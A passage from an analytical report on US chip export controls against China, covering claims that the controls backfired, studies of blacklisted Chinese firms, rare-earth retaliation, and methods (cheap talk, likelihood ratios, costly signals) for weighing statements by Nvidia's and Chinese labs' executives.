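Critics of the controls can accept all of this and still argue that the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. Most businesses don't need the best model. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The Decoder notes that the American company Cursor built its programming model on a Chinese one, and argues that a low price may come to matter more to customers than a small advantage in ability.

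The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese businesses and government services now widely use Chinese models, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* describes growing use in the United States. Jin and colleagues found that American scientists engage with Chinese open-weight models about as much as Chinese scientists do, although the models are nearly absent from American patents. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength lies in having dozens of capable labs rather than a few leading ones.

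Chip controls can do little to stop the spread of Chinese open-weight models, because a company in Texas or Jakarta can download one and run it on Nvidia hardware outside China. Chinese labs gain less from this spread because the company doesn't have to pay them, and Bloomberg Intelligence says China's AI industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. Labs that earn little also have less to spend on their next training run.

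The strength of this argument depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to keep the world building on American models, they offer little protection against a cheap Chinese model six months behind, which is a serious rival. If they are meant to keep China from being first to the most powerful systems, or from running them in very large numbers, the popularity of cheaper models doesn't show that the controls have failed.

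## Testing the claim that the controls built up China's chip industry

According to the backfire claim, the controls reduce China's compute today but also help build a Chinese chip industry that may harm the United States more in the long run than the delay helped it. Testing the claim requires estimating how much of that industry China would have built without the controls.

### From lost sales to a rival industry

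Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese companies buy from Huawei because they can't plan a data centre around chips that the next American rule may take away. In this account, their purchases pay for Huawei's research and production, developers write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the chips get better, and China eventually stops depending on American technology. Castro is the president of ITIF, whose donors include corporations. The paper gives almost no figures, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

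There is good evidence that Chinese buyers are switching to domestic suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* explains how the controls could bring about a switch that Beijing had not. For decades the government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they were reluctant because foreign chips were generally better. The danger of losing foreign supplies gave them their own reason to switch. At least nine Chinese designers of AI chips have now each shipped, or taken orders for, more than 10,000 chips. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of the home market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025.

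Some of the study's figures are weaker evidence. It links a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but the main rule came only in October of that year. Chinese-made chips met about 30 per cent of domestic demand in 2025, against an official target of 70 per cent. The growth in Chinese chipmaking tools probably came mostly from factories that make older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly don't cover. Those factories may be switching to Chinese tools because they fear future controls or because the government tells them to.

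If Chinese companies had taken all of Nvidia's sales in China, which were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, they would have had roughly $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion more a year for research. This estimate assumes that they would have spent between 10.45 per cent and about a fifth of the extra revenue on research. The lower rate is the average for 228 publicly traded Chinese chip companies, which spent 68 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s A-Share Chip Firms Reportedly Pour ¥68B into R&D in Q1–Q3 2025* (2025). The higher rate is that of Huawei, which is not publicly traded. The extra money would be a large addition to the roughly $13 billion a year that the 228 companies spend. The true addition is smaller, because Huawei and its Chinese competitors can't make enough chips to replace all of Nvidia's.

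The evidence that developers are moving their software is mixed. Meituan trained LongCat on Chinese chips and Alibaba is training its next models on its own, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. As for the last steps, Huawei's chips are getting faster, though it would have tried to improve them under any American policy. China still depends on foreign equipment and memory.

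### What China had started before the controls

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, citing the national chip fund of 2014 and Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS study by Gregory Allen with data up to 2024, traces the goal to a government plan of 2006. It also notes that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main rule.

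American restrictions did strengthen that drive, but the decisive one came in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It relied on American chips and had to halt its main operations within weeks. President Trump lifted the ban that summer after ZTE agreed to pay a fine. According to Allen, Chinese leaders treated the episode as a turning point that justified pursuing self-reliance aggressively. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

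The ZTE ban supports part of the backfire claim, because it made Chinese leaders and companies want their own chips more. But it is a poor argument for relaxing the controls now. YMTC acted out of fear of what Washington might do later, and a company with that fear has a reason to replace American suppliers even while the rules let it buy from them. Allen concludes that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to stop trying to replace foreign equipment.

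The dates of China's main measures help separate what the 2022 controls may have caused from what came before them.

| Measure | Start | Timing relative to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| First national chip fund: 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) | September 2014 | Eight years before the October 2022 rule |
| Second fund: 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | October 2019 | Three years before the rule, but after the ZTE ban and the blacklisting of Huawei |
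| Third fund: 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | May 2024 | 19 months after the rule |
| Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba design AI chips | By 2018 | Four years before the rule |
| Target of a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030 | September 2015 | Four years before the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping one to SMIC |
| CXMT develops samples of HBM | By May 2024 | Seven months before the HBM controls |
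| Telecoms operators must remove foreign chips by 2027 | 2024 | After the rule |
| Public data centres must buy more than half their chips from Chinese companies | Shanghai 2024, nationwide 2025 | After the rule |
| New state-funded data centres must use only Chinese AI chips | November 2025 | After the rule |

China had begun funding its chip industry, designing chips and working on lithography well before 2022. The third fund is as large as the first two combined, which may partly reflect the controls, but much of the increase fits the earlier trend. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the same growth rate would have produced a third of about 300 billion yuan. On this crude measure, the controls added some 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion. The funds also invest in many things besides AI chips.

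China's rules on buying domestic products are better evidence that the controls backfired, since the rules for AI chips came after the controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Chinese chip factories have also been under orders to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers. But Beijing chooses to issue such orders, and it might not withdraw them if Washington allowed more sales. It has held back imports of Nvidia's H200 chip even though American rules now allow them.

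Lithography is a good test because the 2015 plan set a deadline. Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. Economics writer Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *America's chip export controls are working* quotes reporting that the machine produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would put China roughly on the schedule it set in 2015. The effort is large, and American Affairs counts about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography around Huawei.

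### Whether China would buy both

Supporters of chip sales expect Chinese companies to buy fewer Huawei chips if they can get Nvidia's. Smith expects Chinese companies to buy every Chinese chip they can and then add American ones. Bresnick describes this as a portfolio in which Beijing funds a domestic industry as insurance while Chinese labs use the best foreign chips they can find. FDD adds that selling freely would let Chinese companies stockpile American parts and copy what they can.

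An article from the Asia Society argues that the controls succeeded by making Chinese companies adopt worse chips during a critical period for AI. It also warns that if Chinese labs buy Nvidia chips, Huawei can export more of its own. The article names Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, as a prominent opponent of the controls. It says he would lift the controls on memory chips altogether and restrict only the most advanced technology, nearly restoring the rules from before 2022. Triolo's side believes the controls sped up China's progress towards self-sufficiency and hurt American chipmakers.

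Other industries show that open trade doesn't reliably prevent a Chinese competitor from emerging. The United States did not restrict exports of equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai that came to buy more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, and those suppliers now serve Chinese carmakers too. Allen uses these cases to warn against assuming that selling to China keeps it dependent on foreign suppliers. They don't prove that controls would have stopped China, and chipmaking equipment is far more complex than either product.

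### How one control can feed the industry while another starves it

A ban on Nvidia's chips raises Huawei's output only if Huawei can make more. Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year and buy a million each from Nvidia and Huawei, while Huawei has enough equipment and memory to make 1.2 million. If Washington bans Nvidia's chips, Huawei sells 200,000 more and the other 800,000 orders go unfilled. Huawei could eventually fill the whole gap if it could buy all the foreign memory it wanted and SMIC could buy all the foreign equipment it wanted.

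Huawei sells every AI chip it can make, so at present the chip ban helps it mainly through higher prices. The price of its Ascend 950PR has risen by about 20,000 yuan this year. On 750,000 chips, that would bring in at most 15 billion yuan more, about 8 per cent of what Huawei spent on research in 2024.

This shortage is also why Smith is probably right about the next few years. While Chinese chips sell out, each Nvidia chip that China imports adds to its total supply and takes few sales from Huawei. If Chinese supply catches up with demand, perhaps around 2030, Nvidia's chips would start to displace Huawei's, and a ban would protect Huawei much more. The backfire claim is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for today. Critics can fairly reply that companies decide now whether to build the factories of 2030, and will build more if they expect Nvidia to stay out. But Beijing's buying rules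 give them much of that assurance whatever Washington does.

Equipment controls similarly hold back SMIC while giving Chinese toolmakers customers who used to prefer foreign machines. But those toolmakers need foreign parts and expertise, and the October 2022 rule cut off much of both. Allen found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after American controls began, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. The early restrictions, from 2018 to 2020, may have made China want its own tools without making them much harder to develop, while the later ones did make them harder to develop. Allen also offers another possible explanation, that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines, which temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

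The stockpiling delays any shortage, because factories can install the machines for years after a ban. The leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers kept increasing their sales in China through 2024, and in July that year ASML's chief executive said Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. Allen concludes that half measures are the worst choice, because they give China nearly all the motivation to replace American suppliers while denying it comparatively little.

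### What studies of Chinese companies found

Economists have tested parts of the mechanism, mostly by studying what happens after BIS puts a Chinese company on the Entity List. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in blacklisted companies with the change in similar companies over the same years. If blacklisted companies' patent filings rise from 100 to 110 while similar companies' filings rise from 100 to 125, the estimated effect is 15 fewer filings, even though the blacklisted companies filed more than before.

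*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, examined company accounts. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, counted patents. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) looked at research spending, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) looked at both research spending and patents. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced changes in suppliers.

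*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. Companies that had imported the removed products serve as a natural comparison for those that had imported the restricted ones.

| Study | Chinese companies | Compared with | Estimated effect |
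|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 on the Entity List, 2012–2024 | Similar companies not on the list, or not yet | Revenue −58%, jobs −33%, assets −36%; no clear change in solvency |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 on the Entity List, 2006–2021 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the Entity List, 2015–2022 | Matched companies | No increase in research spending or in its intensity |
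| Zhang and colleagues | Companies traded on mainland exchanges, 2017–2022 | Companies not on the list, or not yet | Significant increases in patents and research spending |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,382 importers, 2000–2013 | Importers of products that BIS removed from the list | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | 92 under US export restrictions, data to 2023 | Companies under no such restrictions | More new Chinese suppliers; no significant change in the total number |

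The 2007 rule provides the best evidence that losing access can lead to more research. Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from the whole world, so the affected companies couldn't simply buy elsewhere. Their Chinese suppliers' patents in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but that was an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier a year, from a starting point of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, which may favour suppliers that had innovated successfully by then. When they matched the importing companies more closely, the increase in patents remained significant but the increase in research spending did not.

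The seemingly contradictory results for blacklisted companies may reflect effects on different companies. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the blacklisted companies' fields. Together with the switch to Chinese suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues found, this suggests that a restriction can weaken its target while giving the target's Chinese suppliers more business and more reason to innovate. That fits the early steps of the backfire mechanism.

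Hayakawa and Yang found no increase in research spending, while Zhang and colleagues did. The two studies cover different years and choose their comparison companies differently, which may explain the disagreement. Patent counts can also mislead, because a company can file many weak patents. Restrictions may also slow the inflow of foreign knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to other fields.

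None of these studies measures the effect of the controls on AI chips. Most of the data end before or soon after the October 2022 rule, and the Entity List includes companies in industries from aerospace to telecoms. In Albertson and colleagues' data, the average blacklisted company had about 640 employees before its listing, while Huawei has more than 200,000 and strong state backing. Albertson and colleagues also left out companies without at least three years of accounts after blacklisting, so their sample overrepresents companies that survived.

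A bigger difficulty is that the chip and equipment controls apply to the whole country, so a comparison between Chinese companies can't measure a boost that all of them receive. If customers leave a blacklisted chipmaker for another Chinese one, the gap between the two widens, which can look like a loss to the industry even though the customers have only moved within it. A patent count also doesn't show whether SMIC can make a large chip with few defects, or whether CXMT can produce enough memory.

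### What American companies lost

Critics add that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. Nvidia's sales in China were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. It spent about 10 per cent of its revenue on research, so at that rate losing all its Chinese sales would cut research spending by $1.7 billion if nothing replaced them. When the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

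Other customers have so far more than made up for the lost sales to China. In the three months to October 2025, with hardly any H20 sales, Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at thirty leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, and used their calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. Affected companies spent 68 per cent more on research in the two years after the October 2022 rule than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 per cent more. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 per cent in both groups.

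The study counts against the claim that the controls have already damaged American innovation. But the 68 per cent doesn't show that controls help American research, because the 2022 rule affected companies that sell chips and tools for AI, and these companies also gained most from the AI boom.

The costs to American companies are easier to see across all industries. Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers came under export restrictions between 2010 and 2022. The American companies' shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent relative to similar companies, and they did not replace it with sales to new customers elsewhere within three years. The study covers many products besides chips and ends too early to capture much of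 the October 2022 rule's effect, though CSIS's *Collateral Damage* presents it as measuring how the chip controls affected the American semiconductor industry.

Some production also left the United States. In 2021 the three largest American toolmakers sold about 1.6 times as much equipment to Chinese customers as the United States exported to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the toolmakers were supplying more of their Chinese customers from factories abroad. Allen attributes much of this shift to early controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States. Later rules also cover many foreign-made goods, which reduces the incentive to move production abroad.

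ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a more extreme case, in which American chipmakers lose their commercial market in China, and finds that the lower revenue could reduce research and jobs. The harm would be greatest for a company with no other buyers. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for silicon wafers, regardless of which country processes them. On that view, if China can't equip a factory, one will be built somewhere else, such as Taiwan or Arizona. This argument holds while demand for chips is strong, but American companies would miss Chinese sales more in a slump.

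### Chinese limits on rare earths

China can also retaliate by withholding materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors and in some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven of them, and in May its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Some foreign car factories had to stop work. In October 2025 China announced limits on five more of the metals and claimed authority over some foreign goods that contain them, much as the United States does with American technology. It suspended the October measures in November as part of a trade truce.

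Opponents of the chip controls count China's 2025 limits on rare earth exports among the harms the controls have done, but the timing suggests several causes. China announced the April limits two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The October limits came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies, so export controls in general probably played a part. The clearest retaliation for a chip rule involved other metals. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

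The rare-earth limits gave Beijing influence over the chip controls. Bresnick thinks they frightened the Trump administration into a less aggressive technology policy. Supporters of the controls can reply that China's limits encourage other countries to find new supplies, just as the chip controls are said to have encouraged China to build up its own chip industry. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that after China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, companies elsewhere developed alternative supplies and innovated more. Yet 15 years later China still refined about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, so a restriction can spur innovation abroad for a long time without ending other countries' dependence on the one that imposed it.

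## Weighing a statement from someone with an interest

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang met President Trump and then Republican senators while lobbying to sell Nvidia's chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that he told journalists that day that he supported export controls but believed they had not slowed China's progress. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that exactly a year later he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had earlier said there was no evidence of this. Nvidia has money at stake in both remarks, but the second is much better evidence. Five questions help explain why.

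| Question | The controls have not slowed China (2025) | Smugglers get Nvidia chips into China (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the audience? | Journalists, just before a meeting with senators | Senators considering tighter controls |
| What does the speaker gain if people believe it? | Support for chip sales to China | Little, since it strengthens the case for tracking chips |
| What does it cost the speaker if it is false? | Little, because it is a broad opinion | A lot: needless harm to Nvidia, and lying to Congress is a crime |
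| Is the speaker placed to know? | Partly: he knows his customers, but not how Chinese labs would have done without the controls | Largely: Nvidia has sales records and is investigating, though it loses sight of chips after resale |
| Can anyone check it? | Only by estimating the counterfactual | Yes, against court cases and trade records |

### How much free statements can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing directly by making it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled such statements when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. If the speaker and listener want different things, the speaker can't credibly report an exact figure, only a range that contains it. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener learns.

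Suppose the controls have cut China's compute by somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, with every figure equally likely. A chip executive knows the true figure and wants listeners to believe one 10 percentage points lower. If the executive gave an exact figure, listeners would adjust it upward, and the executive would then understate it further. But listeners can believe an executive who says only that "the cut is small" when it is below 70 per cent and "the cut is large" when it is above.

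Listeners who hear "small" will estimate a cut of 35 per cent, the middle of the range from 0 to 70, and those who hear "large" will estimate 85. If the true cut is 75 per cent, the executive would like them to believe 65. Saying "large" puts their estimate 20 points above that, while saying "small" puts it 30 points below, so the executive does better by telling the truth. The dividing line between "small" and "large" is 50 plus twice the gap between the true cut and the cut the executive wants people to believe. Once that gap reaches 25 points, the line reaches 100, and listeners would learn nothing because the executive would say "small" whatever the truth was.

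Farrell and Rabin (*Cheap Talk*, 1996) reject the view that listeners should ignore statements that require nothing of the speaker. A job applicant who wants work that suits her has no reason to lie about her ability, but one who wants the better-paid job regardless will always claim high ability. They suggest starting from a statement's literal meaning and asking why the speaker would want people to believe it. They also observe that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

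A second audience can make a speaker more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. It would have reason to lie to each in private, but in public a lie that helped it with one would hurt it with the other. Nvidia is in a similar position when it talks about Huawei. Calling Huawei a formidable rival may persuade legislators to allow chip sales, but it may also worry Nvidia's shareholders. An additional audience can also make speakers less honest. If heads of state negotiated in public, for example, they might only posture for voters at home.

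*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of theory in which speakers can withhold information that outsiders can check, but can't fake it. What they leave out may then be informative, like the hacking tests missing from Moonshot's published results for K3.

### Statements against interest

People rarely say things that harm them unless they believe them. American courts rely on this when they decide whether to admit the words of someone who can't testify. Under the federal rule, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, a judge may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In criminal cases, the statement may also need supporting evidence.

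The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) explains why an admission against the speaker's own interest doesn't make the remarks around it more credible. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court told judges to assess each remark separately, because Harris's admission exposed him to punishment, while blaming a bigger dealer might have earned him a shorter sentence. Four justices would have excluded everything Harris said, reasoning that the police had already caught him with the drugs, so admitting his part did him little further harm.

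Huang's testimony similarly mixes admissions and excuses. He conceded that smuggling happens, which hurts Nvidia. He also said that the chips leaked through customers of Nvidia's customers and that the company never knowingly diverted any. Those claims help Nvidia, and the concession doesn't make them more credible. The concession itself counts for less than it would have two years earlier, because smuggling prosecutions have since made a denial hard to sustain.

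The wording also matters. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, Huang said in written testimony that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it suspected would divert them. Proof that a customer smuggled chips would not disprove this, because the statement covers only what Huang believed and what Nvidia suspected.

One insider's account can also help check another's. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang in a closed session, according to legislators who were there. But those legislators have interests too. Brian Mast, who criticised both men's evidence, sponsors one of the chip bills.

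### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio combines the answers to the five questions in one number. It is the probability that someone would make a statement if a claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of research at the CIA, gives the rule for using it:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

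The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50 per cent.

The numbers in this example and the next are made up for illustration. Suppose an official would call the controls useless with probability 0.95 if they are useless and 0.90 if they bind. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident that the controls are useless would be only about 51 per cent confident after hearing the official say so.

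If the official is asked about the controls and doesn't call them useless, the listener learns more than if the official does. The probability of not calling them useless is 0.05 if they are useless and 0.10 if they bind, so the odds that they bind double, and even odds become a probability of 67 per cent. Scott Alexander's *Bounded Distrust* gives a Soviet example, in which citizens who heard the government announce a "good" harvest expected hunger because it had not said "glorious".

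Suppose the founder of a Chinese lab privately tells investors that compute is the bottleneck, as DeepSeek's founder reportedly did in a talk that leaked in July 2026. Assume the probability of such a remark is 0.8 if compute is the bottleneck and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio of about 2.7 raises the probability that compute is the bottleneck from 50 to 73 per cent, though the result depends heavily on the 0.3.

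| Probability of the remark if compute is not the bottleneck | Likelihood ratio | Probability that compute is the bottleneck, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 53% |

A founder who is raising money to buy chips, or who would rather blame a shortage than the lab's engineers, might well make the remark even if it were false. That would justify setting the probability of a false remark at 0.5 or more. If investors are likely to back out on hearing that money can't buy enough chips, 0.1 or 0.2 is more reasonable. The starting probability also matters. With the original ratio of 2.7, someone who began at 20 per cent would reach only 40 per cent.

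The rule is harder to apply to statements meant to change events. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick points out that an analyst working mechanically would have taken the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, when Kennedy hoped they would prevent it. When a Chinese ministry warns that new controls will hurt American companies, it may likewise be trying more to deter Washington than to describe the damage.

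### Common errors

One common error is to dismiss a claim because its source has an interest. Alexander, who distrusts Fox News, would still believe its report of a mass shooting, because inventing one would cause a huge scandal while slanted coverage brings only the usual complaints. For similar reasons, Nvidia's published revenue deserves more trust than its chief executive's views on what would be good for America. Interests don't always point the expected way either. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues strongly against chip sales to China while disclosing a holding of Nvidia shares. (The sacrifice may be small, since the same post says Nvidia can sell every chip it makes.)

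*On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to Alexander, says that knowing what a source would never invent is a difficult skill and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern can stop holding once people rely on it. For example, if analysts always believe leaked remarks, companies have a reason to stage leaks.

Some people take Beijing's claim that the controls have failed as evidence that they work, which is right only if Beijing is more likely to make the claim when the controls work than when they fail. An interested party may also say the same thing in either case. thezvi writes of Huang's description of Nvidia's good relationship with TSMC, "If this wasn't true, he would still say the same thing." If that is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Huang's description is not evidence for or against a good relationship.

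Repetition can make weak evidence look overwhelming. If ten founders independently made the remark about compute, each with a ratio of 2.7, the combined ratio would be about 18,000 and the probability would exceed 99.99 per cent. But when ten news outlets repeat one founder's remark, the ratio stays at 2.7 and the probability at 73 per cent. An outlet adds evidence only if it does new reporting, such as finding a second witness or checking a document.

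Executives say so many things that it is easy to quote them selectively. In the April 2026 interview that thezvi reviews, Huang said that China had fully powered data centres sitting empty and plenty of capacity to make chips. He also said that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else in the world. Opponents of the controls can quote the first remark, and supporters can quote the second. Someone weighing Huang's evidence should consider both, and give each less weight because they are so hard to reconcile.

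Testimony reports what the speaker has seen or done, but people also treat forecasts and sales pitches as testimony, and one remark can mix all three. In December 2025 Huang said that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should therefore offer them the most competitive ones it could. He is well placed to know what his customers have refused, but his prediction about what they will refuse is less certain, and his conclusion that Nvidia should sell them better chips is a sales pitch. Testimony also goes out of date, so what a founder said about chip shortages in 2024 is weak evidence about shortages in late 2026.

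Finally, a claim can lose its meaning in translation. *Meaningful Talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2011) emphasises that a listener has to understand a message before judging whether to believe it. It quotes a film scene in which an interpreter reduces a director's detailed instructions to a request to turn and look at the camera. Translators can also get numbers wrong. Chinese speakers count large quantities in units of ten thousand, called *wan*, so 16 *wan* chips are 160,000, and a misplaced decimal point makes the figure wrong by a factor of ten. Even an English quotation may need checking. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) warns that software produced it and advises readers to check the video before quoting from it.

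### When deeds are better evidence than words

A costly act can be more convincing than a statement, but only if it would cost a bluffer more. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers study, because they end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The less productive would end up with 0.5, so they don't study, and the employer can tell the two apart. If the requirement were only 0.8 units, both kinds would study and the employer would learn nothing.

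The high prices that Chinese companies pay for Huawei's chips pass this test fairly well, because a company with easy access to Nvidia's would be wasting its money. Smuggling is also good evidence of unmet demand. Smugglers risk prison, their customers pay extra, and both try to keep the trade secret, so they are unlikely to be doing it to influence what others think.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways governments make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves can do both. A Chinese lab that builds a data centre around Huawei chips likewise spends money now and makes a later return to Nvidia more expensive. In Fearon's model leaders never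 bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found in experiments that both kinds can make a signal more credible when the costs are high.

Governments and companies can also stage actions to improve their bargaining position. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that moves troops to a small neighbour's border after weeks of threats. A country that only wants to frighten its neighbour is almost as likely to do this as one that plans to invade, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

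A refusal to buy American chips is ambiguous in the same way. China may refuse them because its own chips are good enough, because Beijing wants to protect Huawei's sales, or because it hopes Washington will offer something better. A short refusal does China little harm and is easy to reverse, so it fits all three explanations. A refusal that lasts for years, while Chinese labs delay models for lack of chips, would be hard to explain as a bargaining tactic, but Beijing could still be protecting Huawei. And if Chinese companies were paying smugglers extra for similar chips at the same time, the official refusal would be poor evidence that those companies didn't need American chips.

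## Reading statements by AI lab and chip company executives

Executives at Chinese labs have said for years that they are short of chips, even while commentators abroad cited their models as proof that the controls had failed. American labs say much the same about their Chinese rivals, and they benefit if people believe it. Nvidia has mostly denied that Chinese labs are short of chips. Huawei's founder has sounded worried, confident and modest at different times.

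### Chinese labs on their shortage of chips

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet Waves that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He rarely speaks in public, and 姚 (2026) describes that interview and one from May 2023 as the fullest public record of his views. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported for The Information that DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's own money until the spring of 2026, so he had no need to impress investors at the time of the interview. He might have wanted an excuse for trailing American labs, but in 2024 few people expected DeepSeek to keep up with them.

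DeepSeek's researchers made a narrower admission in December 2025. In their technical report on the V3.2 model, they wrote that it had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer computing operations during training. Other researchers can roughly check the compute claim from the model's size and training data, and Epoch AI has estimated that DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 on a fraction of the compute used for GPT-4. But DeepSeek's researchers don't explain whether the company used less compute because it lacked chips, lacked money or chose a smaller training run.

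Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20 per cent chance of leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026). He said OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on its next models, "whereas we are stretched thin", and that serving customers took up most of their own compute.

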